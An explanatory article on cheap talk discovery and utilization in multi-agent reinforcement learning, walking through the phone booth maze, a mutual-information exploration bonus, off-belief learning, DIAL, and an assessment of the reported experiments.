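# Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization: How Learning Agents Find and Use Communication Channels

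## Cheap talk that works only in some places

Cheap talk discovery and utilization is a problem in multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which several agents (programs that observe and act) learn by trial and error from the rewards their joint behaviour earns. The agents share a goal and can send each other free messages, but a message gets through only from certain places. The agents have to find those places and agree on what the messages mean. Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues posed the problem in *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), built a small maze to test it in, and proposed a method for solving it.

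### Talk that costs nothing

"Cheap talk" is a term from game theory. Farrell's (1987) *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* used it for communication that is costless, nonbinding (the sender stays free to act as it likes afterwards) and nonverifiable (no third party, such as a court, can check whether the message was true). Such messages can still matter, because a listener may act on them.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and a firm that must offer her either a demanding job or an undemanding one. The firm initially considers high and low ability equally likely. If she has high ability and gets the demanding job, she gains 2 and the firm gains 1. If she has low ability and gets the undemanding job, she gains 1 and the firm gains 3. If the job doesn't match her ability, neither gains anything. Sally has no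 reason to lie, so she can tell the firm her ability, and on average she then gains 1.5 and the firm gains 2.

But nothing in the game forces the firm to listen. Suppose it ignores Sally and always offers the undemanding job, which is its best choice at even odds (1.5 on average, against 0.5 for the demanding one). Sally's messages then have no effect, so she might as well send random ones. If she does, the firm is right to ignore them. Neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour alone, so this is an equilibrium, even though Sally's average has dropped to 0.5 and the firm's to 1.5.

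In a babbling equilibrium, the sender picks messages with the same probabilities whatever it knows, and the receiver does what is best given its initial beliefs (Wolitzky 2024, *Lecture 4*, MIT teaching notes). Every cheap talk game has such an equilibrium. If the sender and receiver have the same interests, the game also has a fully revealing equilibrium, in which the receiver learns everything the sender knows.

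Farrell and Rabin think babbling is an absurd prediction for Sally and the firm, since both speak English and "my ability is high" means something before the game begins. That argument depends on a shared language. Without one, as they point out, Sally could just as well say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, provided the firm understands the code. Agents that learn from scratch start with no shared code, although any code would work.

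### Teams that learn to communicate

The usual model of a team task is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes a version in which every agent picks an action at each step using only what it has observed so far. The environment then moves to a new state, each agent receives its own new observation, and the team receives one shared reward. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A solution is a set of policies, one per agent, each mapping that agent's own history to an action.

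Finding the best set is NEXP-complete, which roughly means that the work grows doubly exponentially in the worst case. Communication can help because one agent may see what another cannot. Amato notes that if messages are instantaneous, free and noiseless, agents do best in theory by telling each other everything they observe at every step. That is usually too much to share, so researchers have worked on what agents should send, when and to whom.

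In early work, people designed the messages by hand. Later methods let agents develop their own codes, and the study of these codes is called emergent communication. *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as research on how agents with no initial linguistic knowledge come to communicate through interaction.

Existing methods rarely address *where* to send a message. According to Lo and colleagues, they assume that agents know about the channel in advance and can use it in every state. Their counterexample is a pair of satellites that communicate by laser. The link works only while each satellite is in the other's line of sight, so they must get into position before they can exchange messages. A mountain can block a radio link in the same way.

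This description of the field is a little too sweeping. In *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication*, Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2022) find that many methods, especially the early ones, connect every agent to every other, but they also list systems that allow messages only between nearby agents, including one that limits each agent to its three closest neighbours. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (2026) also treats limited range as a known constraint, and its remedy is to exchange messages over several rounds. So position already matters in some of this work. In the neighbour-based systems, the designer supplies the rule that links the agents, and the agents mostly learn what to send along the links. Lo and colleagues add the need for agents to discover that a channel exists on the far side of the room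 and go there.

### The phone booth maze

In the test environment, a sender and a receiver start in separate rooms, of length 8 and 4. The receiver has to leave through the correct one of two exits, an upper and a lower one, but only the sender observes which is correct. A cable connects a phone booth in the sender's room to one in the receiver's room. The sender's room also contains two decoys, which look like booths in the agents' observations but connect to nothing. In the single-booth version described here, the decoys stay in the same place across episodes.

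The movement actions are up, down, left, right and stay put, and the hint actions are hint-up and hint-down. A hint from the sender works only when both agents are in the connected booths. It then changes one number in the receiver's observation to −1 for hint-up or 1 for hint-down. An episode lasts at most 20 steps.

The names of the hints are for human readers only. The receiver gets a −1 or a 1, and nothing in the environment links −1 to the upper exit.

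The team earns 1 if the receiver takes the right exit, −0.5 if it takes the wrong one, and nothing otherwise. If the receiver picks the right exit with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-0.5) = 1.5p - 0.5.$$

A receiver that guesses has $p = 0.5$ and earns 0.25 on average. With perfect communication, $p = 1$ and the team earns 1, so the sender's one bit is worth 0.75. Guessing also beats staying in the room, which earns 0, and would do so for any $p$ above one third. This matters for learning because a team that never finds the booth can settle for guessing and still earn a positive average reward.

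### The two halves of the problem, formally

Lo and colleagues split each agent's actions into two sets. Environment actions, $A_{env}$, affect only the state of the environment. Communicative actions, $A_{comm}$, have no immediate effect on the state or the reward but can alter what another agent observes. In the maze, movements belong to $A_{env}$ and hints to $A_{comm}$.

The designer makes this split, so the agents discover where to talk but not what can serve as a signal, because two actions are already marked as messages. In a general Dec-POMDP, any action can carry information if another agent sees its effects. For example, a sender that the receiver can see could signal the upper exit by stepping left. Lo and colleagues set such implicit signalling aside, and the wall between the two rooms rules it out in the maze.

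A state is *communicative* if at least one agent in it can change another agent's observation by taking an action in $A_{comm}$. The set of all such states is $S_{comm}$. A state includes the positions of both agents, so it is not communicative just because the sender is in the right booth. If the rooms were corridors of 8 and 4 cells, the two agents could occupy 32 combinations of positions, and exactly one would be communicative.

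The definition of discovery uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The two quantities here are one agent's action and another agent's observation. For a state $s$, let $MI(s)$ be the sum of this measure over all ordered pairs of different agents. In the maze it is zero unless both agents are in the connected booths, since nothing the sender does elsewhere has any effect on what the receiver sees. Discovery is then the problem of learning a policy $\pi$ whose movements maximize the discounted sum

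$$\nu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k \, MI(s_{t+k})\Big].$$

Discounting favours policies that get to the channel quickly. The formula does not include the task reward, so if it is taken literally, the best discovery policy for the maze sends both agents to their booths by the shortest route and keeps them there until time runs out, and they never use the exits.

Utilization picks up at that point. It is the problem of learning a policy in which agents use communicative actions to share information, and the measure is the ordinary discounted reward,

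$$R^\pi_t = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k}\Big],$$

where $r_{t+k}$ is the team's reward $k$ steps later. An optimal utilization policy does at least as well as every other policy from every history that ends in a communicative state. How the agents get into such a state is no part of this half of the problem.

The usual setting is a special case of this one. If every pair of cells in the two rooms had a working phone line between them, all equally good, $S_{comm}$ would be the whole state space and a message could get through from anywhere. No policy would gain an advantage on $\nu$ by moving to one place rather than another, so there would be nothing to discover. The condition on utilization would cover every history and become the ordinary aim of earning as much reward as possible. This is why Lo and colleagues say that they "strictly generalise" the usual setting.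 Their setting is more general about where agents can communicate, but it assumes just as much about which actions count as messages.

### Why the booth is hard to find

A trip to the booth earns nothing by itself. It pays only if the partner has gone to the other booth, the sender gives a hint there, and the receiver interprets the hint as the sender's code requires. The reward arithmetic shows how little there is to reward partial success, assuming the receiver always gets out in time:

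| Sender | Receiver | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never visits the booth | Guesses | 0.25 |
| Gives hints that follow a code, from the booth | Never visits its booth, guesses | 0.25 |
| Gives random hints, from the booth | Gets the hints | 0.25 |
| Gives hints that follow a code, from the booth | Gets the hints, ignores them | 0.25 |
| Gives hints that follow a code, from the booth | Gets the hints, reads them backwards | −0.5 |
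| Gives hints that follow a code, from the booth | Gets the hints, reads them correctly | 1 |

The middle rows are what game theorists call babbling. The maze adds another way to get stuck. If the receiver never goes to its booth, the sender gains nothing by going to the other one, and vice versa, so both agents staying away is also an equilibrium. The backwards row is more harmful, because a receiver that starts to trust the hints before the two agents share a code can do worse than one that guesses.

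Random exploration won't help much either. Suppose, for illustration, that the two agents wander independently at random and each is in its connected booth on one step in ten. Both are then in place on one step in a hundred. The sender picks at random from seven actions, two of which are hints, so a message gets through on about one step in 350. Even when the receiver then leaves by the right exit, the reward of 1 gives the agents very little information, since half of all blind guesses earn the same reward. The reward also arrives some steps after the hint, once the receiver has walked to the exit, so the learning algorithm has to work out which earlier action to credit.

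Lo and colleagues call this a joint exploration problem because neither agent can find out what the booth is worth unless the other explores it at the same time. They hypothesize that the problem becomes easier if the agents first learn to reach communicative states, with a separate incentive for doing so, and only then learn to use the channel.

Sending a hint in the single-booth maze carries no penalty, but the walk to the booth also takes time. Discounting penalizes this delay only mildly. At the discount factor of 0.99 that Lo and colleagues use, a correct exit on the last of the 20 steps is still worth about 0.83 from the start of the episode, far more than an immediate guess. The step limit is harsher because the walk to the booths, any wait for the partner and the receiver's walk to the exit must all fit into 20 steps. A team that runs out of time earns 0, less than it would have got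 by guessing.

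## Finding the channel by measuring influence on another agent's observations

Lo and colleagues give the agents a reason to visit the booths by using $I(A;O)$, the mutual information between the sender's action $A$ and the receiver's next observation $O$. This quantity can be above zero wherever a message can reach the receiver, even if the receiver does not understand the message, so it can guide agents to the channel before they share a code.

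### How many bits get through

Mutual information builds on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a quantity $X$ takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its entropy in bits is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a foregone conclusion has 0. Lo and colleagues compute

$$I(A;O) = H(A) + H(O) - H(A,O),$$

where $H(A,O)$ is the entropy of the action and the observation taken together. An equivalent form is easier to work out by hand:

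$$I(A;O) = H(O) - H(O \mid A).$$

This is the uncertainty about what the receiver will observe, minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows what the sender did.

To get the probabilities, the training program tries each of the sender's seven actions from a given state in a simulator of the maze and records what the receiver would observe after each one. It then weights each result by how likely the sender is to choose that action. Unless both agents are in the connected booths, all seven results are the same and $I(A;O)$ is 0.

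Now put both agents in the connected booths and let the sender pick all seven actions with equal probability. A hint sets the number in the receiver's observation to −1 or 1. Lo and colleagues don't specify its value when no hint arrives, so assume a third value, such as 0, that makes silence visible. Each hint then has probability 1/7 and silence has 5/7. The sender's action completely determines the observation, so $H(O \mid A) = 0$ and

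$$I(A;O) = \tfrac{2}{7}\log_2 7 + \tfrac{5}{7}\log_2 \tfrac{7}{5} \approx 0.80 + 0.35 = 1.15 \text{ bits}.$$

About 0.86 bits of this total concern whether the sender gave a hint, and only 0.29 bits concern which hint it was, which is what the receiver needs to know.

A noisy booth sometimes drops a hint, so the receiver observes silence instead. If it drops half of them, $H(O)$ falls to about 0.735 bits. Each hint leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it will arrive, and hints make up 2/7 of the actions, so $H(O \mid A)$ is about 0.286 bits. The mutual information is the difference, about 0.45 bits. With drop probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, it is about 0.95 and 0.67 bits, respectively.

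### A bonus for being there and a term for speaking

Lo and colleagues use this quantity in two ways. They add it to the team's reward as a bonus,

$$R'(s_t,a_t) = R(s_t,a_t) + \beta\, I(A;O),$$

with $\beta = 2$. In bits, and with seven equally likely actions, the bonus at a noiseless booth is about 2.3 per step. The most the team can earn from the task itself is 1, once. While this bonus lasts, the agents gain far more by standing in the booths than by solving the maze.

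The agents still have to reach the two booths at the same time by chance, because the bonus is zero until both are there. Once they are, they earn it immediately, without needing a hint, a code or a lucky exit.

The bonus doesn't teach the sender to communicate, because the simulator tries every action the sender could take, so the result depends on the state and not on the action the sender chooses. A sender that stands still in the booth earns as much as one that gives a hint. *Empowerment* (2013) draws the same distinction for empowerment, a related measure of the most information an agent's actions could carry to its own later sensor readings. An agent that seeks empowerment works out how it could affect the world but may never do so.

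For this reason Lo and colleagues also put mutual information into the loss, the number that training tries to lower by adjusting the weights $\theta$ of the agent's neural network:

$$L(\theta) = L^{OBL}(\theta) - \kappa\, I(A;O;\pi_\theta),$$

with $\kappa = 1$. Here $L^{OBL}$ is the loss of the base algorithm, off-belief learning (OBL), which keeps the agents from settling on a code too early. The second term uses the action probabilities of the sender's current policy $\pi_\theta$. For a sender that never gives hints it is 0, even in the booth, and training can lower the loss by making hints more likely. Lo and colleagues call the whole discovery method CTDL, short for cheap talk discovery learning.

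### Which sender conveys the most?

According to Lo and colleagues, mutual information is highest when a sender in a communicative state favours the communicative actions equally. The definitions imply that, if silence is visible, a sender that gives only hints, half up and half down, conveys 1 bit, which is less than the 1.15 bits from a sender that picks at random from all seven actions. The maximum is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, reached when the sender uses hint-up, hint-down and silence one third of the time each, because silence then works as a third message.

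The same calculation for the noisy booths gives:

| Chance that the booth drops a hint | All seven actions equally likely | Two hints only, equally likely | Best mix of hints and silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.15 bits | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.26 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

In every row, the best mix has the sender giving a hint on about two-thirds of its steps. So the claim is right that the two hints should be equally likely and that a sender starting from random choices should give more of them, but it is wrong if it means the sender should only give hints. A sender could reach the 1.58 bits by giving each hint with probability 1/3 and taking each of the other five actions (the four moves and staying put) with probability 1/15, though some of the moves would take it out of the booth.

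The result depends on the assumption about silence. If the number instead stays at −1 when no hint arrives, silence looks like hint-up, and the receiver can tell only two outcomes apart. The maximum is then 1 bit. A sender can reach it by giving the two hints equally often, but also by giving hint-down half the time and standing still otherwise.

### Reaching the booth

Lo and colleagues tested discovery in the single-booth maze by counting how many steps the sender took to reach the connected booth. They trained each method for 12,000 episodes, with four random seeds, and compared CTDL with five alternatives:

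- independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns the value of its own actions and treats the other agent as part of the environment
- OBL without the mutual information terms
- QMIX, which combines the agents' action values into a team value during training
- MAA2C, which trains the agents' policies with the help of a central critic
- independent Q-learning with a reward for social influence.

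With CTDL, the sender reached the booth in the optimal number of steps. None of the other methods got it there within the 20-step limit. In these tests each agent always took the action it rated highest, so the failures mean the senders had not learned to go to the booth, though they may have walked into it many times while exploring.

This result shows how little the task reward helps, even for QMIX and MAA2C, which use the full state during training. It is weaker evidence that CTDL explores well, because the CTDL agents earned a bonus at the booth, while agents in four of the five alternatives had no extra incentive to go anywhere. Agents in two other variants also found the channel when Lo and colleagues gave them a hand-made bonus of 1 whenever both were in the connected booths. With mutual information, the designer doesn't have to mark the right spot by hand.

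Once in the booths, agents with the hand-made bonus preferred actions that kept them there, including some that were not hints. The CTDL sender preferred the two hints over the other five actions, but preferred them equally whichever exit was correct, so it had not begun to form a code. CTDL also did best at discovery, and Lo and colleagues think this policy explains why. CTDL's bonus is a more likely cause, because preferring hints once in the booth doesn't shorten the walk there.

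### Choosing between booths

A second maze has smaller rooms, of length 5 and 3, and three working booths. One is perfect, one carries a penalty of 0.4 for using it, and one has no penalty but loses hints with a probability of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, depending on the experiment. The noisy booth is closer to the sender than the perfect one.

Agents with the hand-made bonus consistently went to the noisy booth because it was closer and gave the same bonus as the perfect one. Agents with the mutual information bonus went to the perfect booth. Agents trained with every method learned to avoid the costly booth because its fee was subtracted from their reward. Mutual information doesn't explain this, since the costly booth transmits as well as the perfect one and has the same $I(A;O)$.

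At a drop probability of 0.1, the agents with the mutual information bonus made fewer visits to the perfect booth. This may be because the bonus there is only slightly larger than at the noisy booth. Suppose the perfect booth is two steps further away and all seven actions are equally likely. Agents that walk on to it give up two steps of bonus at the noisy booth, worth about 3.8 in total, and then gain only about 0.4 more per step. They need nine or ten steps to make up the loss, in an episode of 20. At a drop probability of 0.5, they give up about 1.8 and gain 1.4 more per step, so they make up the loss after two steps.

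Lo and colleagues call their bonus a "pseudomeasure" of channel capacity, the most information a channel can carry per use. The table above supports this description, since the values in its first column rank the booths in the same order as the capacities in its last column, though the values are lower.

### Influence on actions

The reward for social influence is the closest relative among the alternatives. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reward an agent for changing what other agents do. For agent $k$, the reward is

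$$c^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{KL}\big[\,p(a^j \mid a^k, s^j)\,\big\|\,p(a^j \mid s^j)\,\big].$$

The first distribution gives agent $j$'s likely actions after the action $k$ took. The second is the average over the actions $k$ might have taken instead. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are. On average, the reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions. To train messages, Jaques and colleagues replace $k$'s action with its message.

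In their experiments, every agent receives each message at the next step, so there is no channel to find. In both games tested, agents rewarded for the influence of their messages earned more as a group for most of training. In one of the games, *Cleanup*, the best setting trained messages using only the influence reward.

Lo and colleagues say this reward fails in the maze because messages have an effect in only a few states. That can't be the whole explanation, because $I(A;O)$ is also zero in all the other states. A likelier reason is that an untrained receiver behaves much the same whatever number it observes, so even in the booth the sender barely influences its actions and earns almost no reward. The receiver, in turn, has no reason to react to hints that don't yet follow a code. $I(A;O)$ avoids this deadlock because it is positive as soon as hints arrive.

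$I(A;O)$ does not measure whether the messages are useful. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a survey, distinguishes positive signalling, where the messages depend on the state, from positive listening, where they change what the listener does. A sender that gives random hints to a receiver that ignores them achieves neither, but $I(A;O)$ is still a full bit. Influence on actions is a more selective measure because, as Jaques and colleagues argue, a listener trained only on the task reward will change its plans only if the message helps it. Their agents that were more open to influence also tended to get more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in *Cleanup* and 0.34 in the other game, *Harvest*.

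### Influence on states

*Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (Wang, Wang et al., 2019) measures something closer to $I(A;O)$. Its method rewards an agent when its position and action change the probabilities of another agent's next state. In one test task, two agents must get through a door that stays open only while one of them stands on a switch, and they earn nothing until both are on the other side. Standing on the switch matters only if the partner is at the door, just as standing in one booth of the phone booth maze matters only if the partner is in the other.

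Their reward identified these pairs of positions, and the agents learned the task. Agents with the social influence reward did not learn it within the same training period, even with an added curiosity bonus. This is independent evidence that influence on actions is a poor guide to where agents can affect each other.

Wang and colleagues also found a weakness that CTDL probably shares. In a maze with three doors, only one of which led to a reward, agents trained on influence alone still treated all three doors alike after 7,400 updates. A second version of the influence reward, which weights influence by its value to the other agent, singled out the useful door. $I(A;O)$ has no such weighting, so in a maze with several receivers it would draw the sender just as strongly to a booth connected to an agent that has no use for the message.

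Lo and colleagues didn't test either version in their maze. They write that the measure might behave like their own, but that it is harder to compute and needs the full state during training. This objection is a little odd, because their own method needs a simulator. Wang and colleagues estimate their probabilities from experience, by counting what followed each combination of states and actions. For one task, the counts took 1.6 gigabytes of memory per agent. Replacing them with a small neural network added some noise and slowed learning slightly.

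Later work uses similar ideas. *PIMAEX* (2025) generalizes the social influence reward and uses it for exploration. *Credit Assignment and Efficient Exploration based on Influence Scope* (2025) rewards agents for reaching new states, but counts only the parts of the state that each agent can influence.

### Where the method breaks

CTDL depends on the simulator because computing $I(A;O)$ requires comparing what the receiver would observe after each of seven actions taken from the same state. An agent outside a simulator takes one action and can't go back to try the others. The simulator also already contains the cable between the booths, so the training program can identify the communicative states before the agents have learned anything, and the agents then learn how to reach them.

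Lo and colleagues suggest that a learned model of the environment could replace the simulator, but they haven't tested this. Counting, as Wang and colleagues do, would bring back part of the original problem, because the agents would have to send hints from the connected booths many times before they could tell from the counts that anything happens there.

The method also assumes that a message arrives at the next step. If the line had a delay of three steps, the receiver's next observation would be the same whatever the sender did, and the bonus at the booth would be zero. The program could look further ahead, but over three steps the sender has $7^3 = 343$ possible sequences of actions, and each further step multiplies that number by seven. Lo and colleagues add that in richer settings many other parts of the receiver's observation may change at the same time, which makes the message's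 effect harder to identify.

The wall between the rooms hides another difficulty. Suppose it had a window, through which the receiver could see part of the sender's room but not the booth. In view of the window, the four moves each take the sender to a different cell, while staying put and the two hints leave it where it is. With all seven actions equally likely,

$$I(A;O) = \tfrac{4}{7}\log_2 7 + \tfrac{3}{7}\log_2 \tfrac{7}{3} \approx 2.13 \text{ bits},$$

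almost twice the value at the booth. The bonus would draw the sender to the window instead.

Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, used this effect in a dungeon game. They gave a computer-controlled character a measure called transfer empowerment, which is the character's potential influence on what the player's character can sense. When calculated one step ahead, the measure was above zero only within the player's field of view. Used alone, it would have made the computer-controlled character move closer to the player.

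The designer of the maze has already marked the hints as messages, so a simple fix would be to compare only the two hints and staying put. The measured influence would then be 0 bits at the window and up to 1.58 bits at the booth. But this would rule out movement, which can be a good signal. In *Cleanup*, an agent that Jaques and colleagues had trained with the influence reward moved only when it was going after an apple, so another agent that saw it move could infer that there was an apple outside its own field of view. A receiver at the window could learn to read the sender's steps in the same way, and the team would not need the booth.

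## Agreeing on a code once the channel is found

Once both agents are in the connected booths, hints get through, but they don't yet mean anything. Suppose the sender gives the matching hint (hint-up for the upper exit, hint-down for the lower) with probability $p$, and the receiver follows the hint with probability $q$. The receiver takes the right exit if the sender matches and the receiver follows, or if both do the opposite. The chance of success is therefore

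$$pq + (1-p)(1-q),$$

and the expected reward is 1.5 times that, minus 0.5. Rearranged, the reward is

$$0.25 + 3\,(p-\tfrac12)(q-\tfrac12).$$

At $p = q = \tfrac12$ the team earns 0.25, the same as guessing without hints. If only one agent changes, one of the brackets is still zero, so the reward stays at 0.25. If both move to 0.6, the reward rises only to 0.28. If the sender moves to 0.6 and the receiver to 0.4, it falls to 0.22. Differences this small are hard to notice when each exit earns either 1 or −0.5. An agent would have to average about 625 episodes to reduce the random error in its average to 0.03, the size of these differences.

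The reward reaches its maximum of 1 under two codes, $p = q = 1$ and $p = q = 0$. In the second code, hint-up means the lower exit. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes the same pair of codes in a standard game with two states, two messages and two actions.

### Is guessing a trap?

In theory, simple learners can move away from $p = q = \tfrac12$. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) describes a model with urns. The sender has one urn for each state, containing a ball for each signal, and the receiver has one urn for each signal, containing a ball for each act. Each player draws a ball and puts it back, and if the act is right, each adds another ball of the same kind. The paper reports an earlier proof that with two states, two signals and two acts, these players always end up with a perfect code. The proof concerns the long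 run and doesn't guarantee that they get there quickly.

Their results show that players agree on a working code less reliably in larger games. With three exits and three hints, two hints could come to mean the same exit while the third stands for both of the others. The receiver would then succeed only two-thirds of the time, and the players can get stuck with this code permanently.

The maze is also easy because its two exits are equally likely to be correct, so a receiver gains from any hint that is even slightly informative. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if there is a single best way to act without messages, a receiver should ignore messages that are close to random. For example, if the upper exit were correct 70% of the time, a receiver should always go up unless the sender gave the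 matching hint more than 70% of the time. Below that level, the receiver has no reason to listen, so the sender has no reason to improve.

### Off-belief learning

During discovery, Lo and colleagues use off-belief learning to keep the agents from settling on either code. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, designed it for agents that have to cooperate with partners they have never met. It works as follows:

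1. Fix a policy $\pi_0$, usually one that picks actions at random.
2. Take what agent $i$ has seen and done, $\tau^i$, and work out how likely each full history $\tau$ is if everyone has followed $\pi_0$ so far. This gives the belief $B_{\pi_0}(\tau \mid \tau^i)$.
3. For each action $a$, calculate the average reward if the agent takes $a$ now and everyone follows the new policy $\pi_1$ from then on:

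$$Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a \mid \tau^i) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim B_{\pi_0}(\tau^i)}\big[R(s,a) + V^{\pi_1}(\tau')\big].$$

4. Let $\pi_1$ favour the actions with the highest values.

Here $s$ is the current state, $\tau'$ is the history after the action, and $V^{\pi_1}$ is the reward that follows under $\pi_1$.

In the maze, a random sender gives hint-up with probability 1/7 whichever exit is correct, so a receiver that observes −1 still considers both exits equally likely. The receiver does learn that the sender is in the booth, whatever the hint was meant to convey. The sender gains nothing by preferring one hint, because the receiver treats the hints as random.

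Hu, Lerer and colleagues show the effect in a small game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light bulb for free, or give up 5 to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet. Either player can also quit for a small reward. They trained ten pairs in the ordinary way, with each pair learning together, and then swapped partners. The new pairs earned 10 in about half the cases and −10 in the rest, because some Alices used "on" for the dog and others for the cat. Agents trained with OBL removed the barrier and earned 5 with any partner. They never used the bulb, although a pair with a shared code could have earned 10.

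OBL can also run in levels, with each level's policy serving as $\pi_0$ for the next. This lets agents gradually build conventions on top of messages that already have a literal meaning. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, the average score rose from 20.92 out of 25 at level 1 to 24.10 at level 4. In the maze, extra levels shouldn't help. A level 1 sender gives both hints equally often whichever exit is correct, so a level 2 receiver still can't learn anything about the exit from them.

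Even level 1 isn't always free of conventions in practice. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) reports a "convention gap" in Hanabi of 1.57 percentage points at level 1 and 21.68 at level 5. The gap measures how far play goes beyond the literal content of hints. According to *The Convention Gap* (2026), theory doesn't require the gap to be zero at level 1, partly because the agent's actual partner is trained rather than random.

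The proof that OBL always leads to the same policy also applies only to games where players take turns. If two agents act at once and have to match each other's choice, OBL can settle on either option. The agents in the maze act at the same time, so they could still form conventions about how they move. But the receiver observes a hint only after the sender has given it, so the argument about hints still holds.

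### Why avoid a code during discovery?

Lo and colleagues give two reasons for agents to find the channel before agreeing on a code. A code would affect the agents' rewards during the search for the channel, and agents without one should adapt more easily if the channel changes. Their example is a maze in which the booths invert every message, so that hint-up arrives as hint-down. They expect agents with no preference for either hint to adapt faster, but they didn't test this.

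The $p$–$q$ example gives some reason for doubt. In the inverted booths, a pair that has already learned a code would start at −0.5, while a pair without one would start at 0.25. But either agent in the first pair could raise the reward to 1 by reversing its half of the code, so the rewards would push it strongly in that direction. If both reversed at once, they would be wrong again. In the second pair, neither agent could gain anything by changing alone, so that pair might well take longer to reach 1 despite its higher starting reward.

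### Correcting the sender through the channel

The simplest way to agree on a code is for the sender to treat messages like any other action and learn which ones earn the most reward. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL). In the maze, however, both hints earn 0.25 on average until the receiver responds to them, so the sender's updates cancel out.

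Their alternative is differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), which connects the two agents' neural networks during training. The sender's network outputs a real number $m$ instead of choosing between two messages. The training program adds random noise to $m$, squashes the result to a value between 0 and 1, and feeds it to the receiver's network, which predicts the reward for each action. If the prediction is wrong, the program calculates which small change in the message would have reduced the error and adjusts the sender's weights accordingly.

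To see why this helps, suppose the receiver's untrained network happens to predict a slightly higher reward for the upper exit when the message is larger. The receiver goes up, predicting a reward of 0.25. If the upper exit was correct, the actual reward is 1. A larger message would have made the prediction more accurate, so training increases the sender's message for "upper". If the lower exit was correct, the reward is −0.5, so training decreases the message for "lower". The two messages move apart, which gives the receiver a difference to respond to. Chance differences in the initial weights can therefore decide which of the two codes the pair adopts.

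After training, the agents have to use discrete messages, so the program applies a hard threshold that turns the message into 1 if $m$ is above zero and 0 otherwise. The noise during training makes this switch less disruptive because the sender does better with large positive or negative numbers, which the threshold hardly changes. With a standard deviation of 2, which Foerster and colleagues used in most of their experiments, a message of 6 nearly always arrives as a value between 0.88 and 1, while a message of 0.5 can arrive as almost anything between 0.03 and 0.99. They found the noise essential for successful training.

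DIAL requires a single program to train both agents, with access to both networks. Eccles and colleagues object that this effectively treats several agents as one. They keep the agents separate and add two training terms. One encourages speakers to send different messages in different situations, and the other encourages listeners to act differently when they receive different messages. Each agent can then learn from its own term even if the other hasn't yet attached any meaning to the messages.

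### From discovery to utilization

Lo and colleagues call their full method cheap talk discovery and utilization learning (CTDUL). It starts with CTDL, the discovery method, then switches to DIAL for the messages. At the switch, independent Q-learning replaces OBL, because agents that treat every hint as random could never agree on a code. The bonus for standing in the booths presumably also ends.

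DIAL needed changes to work in the maze. The original version processes a whole episode in order so that it can trace an error back from the receiver's action to the message that influenced it, but Lo and colleagues' learning algorithm draws individual steps from memory. They therefore added a second memory for complete episodes in which messages got through, with flags on the steps where an error can pass from one agent to the other. If this memory held every episode, DIAL would train early on mostly with episodes in which the booths played no part.

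In the paper's pseudocode, the program stores an episode when it observes high mutual information, so DIAL also depends on the discovery stage's measure of influence to select the episodes it learns from. That measure can be high even if the sender stands still, so a stored episode may not be one in which a message got through.

Lo and colleagues set the time of the switch by hand, after trying different values for the task. The timing probably matters a good deal. If the switch comes too early, the agents may not reach the booths reliably enough to practise. They also have to keep going to the booths for a while after the switch, even though the trip earns nothing extra until a code starts to form. Lo and colleagues suggest that a program could make the switch automatically once the agents find the channel consistently, but they haven't built this.

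### Results in the maze

CTDUL and the baselines each trained in the single-booth maze for 80,000 episodes, with four random seeds. CTDUL earned a reward clearly above 0.25, while every baseline converged to guessing. In the successful runs, the receiver waited in its booth for a hint and then went to the exit the code indicated.

They also removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Change to CTDUL | Result |
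|---|---|
| No mutual information terms | Guessing |
| No DIAL | Guessing |
| Independent Q-learning in place of OBL during discovery | Markedly lower reward |

The first result fits the earlier finding that agents don't reach the booths without an incentive. The second is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on what replaced DIAL. If training continued with OBL, no code could have formed, however long it lasted. The result is more interesting if independent Q-learning replaced DIAL, because it then shows that ordinary trial and error wasn't enough even for two agents that already knew where to go.

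Lo and colleagues take the third result as evidence that agents shouldn't form conventions during discovery. The result supports that view, but their version of OBL also had the advantage of exact beliefs. Each agent had the correct probabilities for everything in the other room, assuming past play was random, whereas Hu, Lerer and colleagues usually train a separate model to estimate what an agent can't see. Replacing OBL therefore removes both the exact beliefs and the protection against conventions. Testing OBL with learned beliefs would have helped to separate the two effects.

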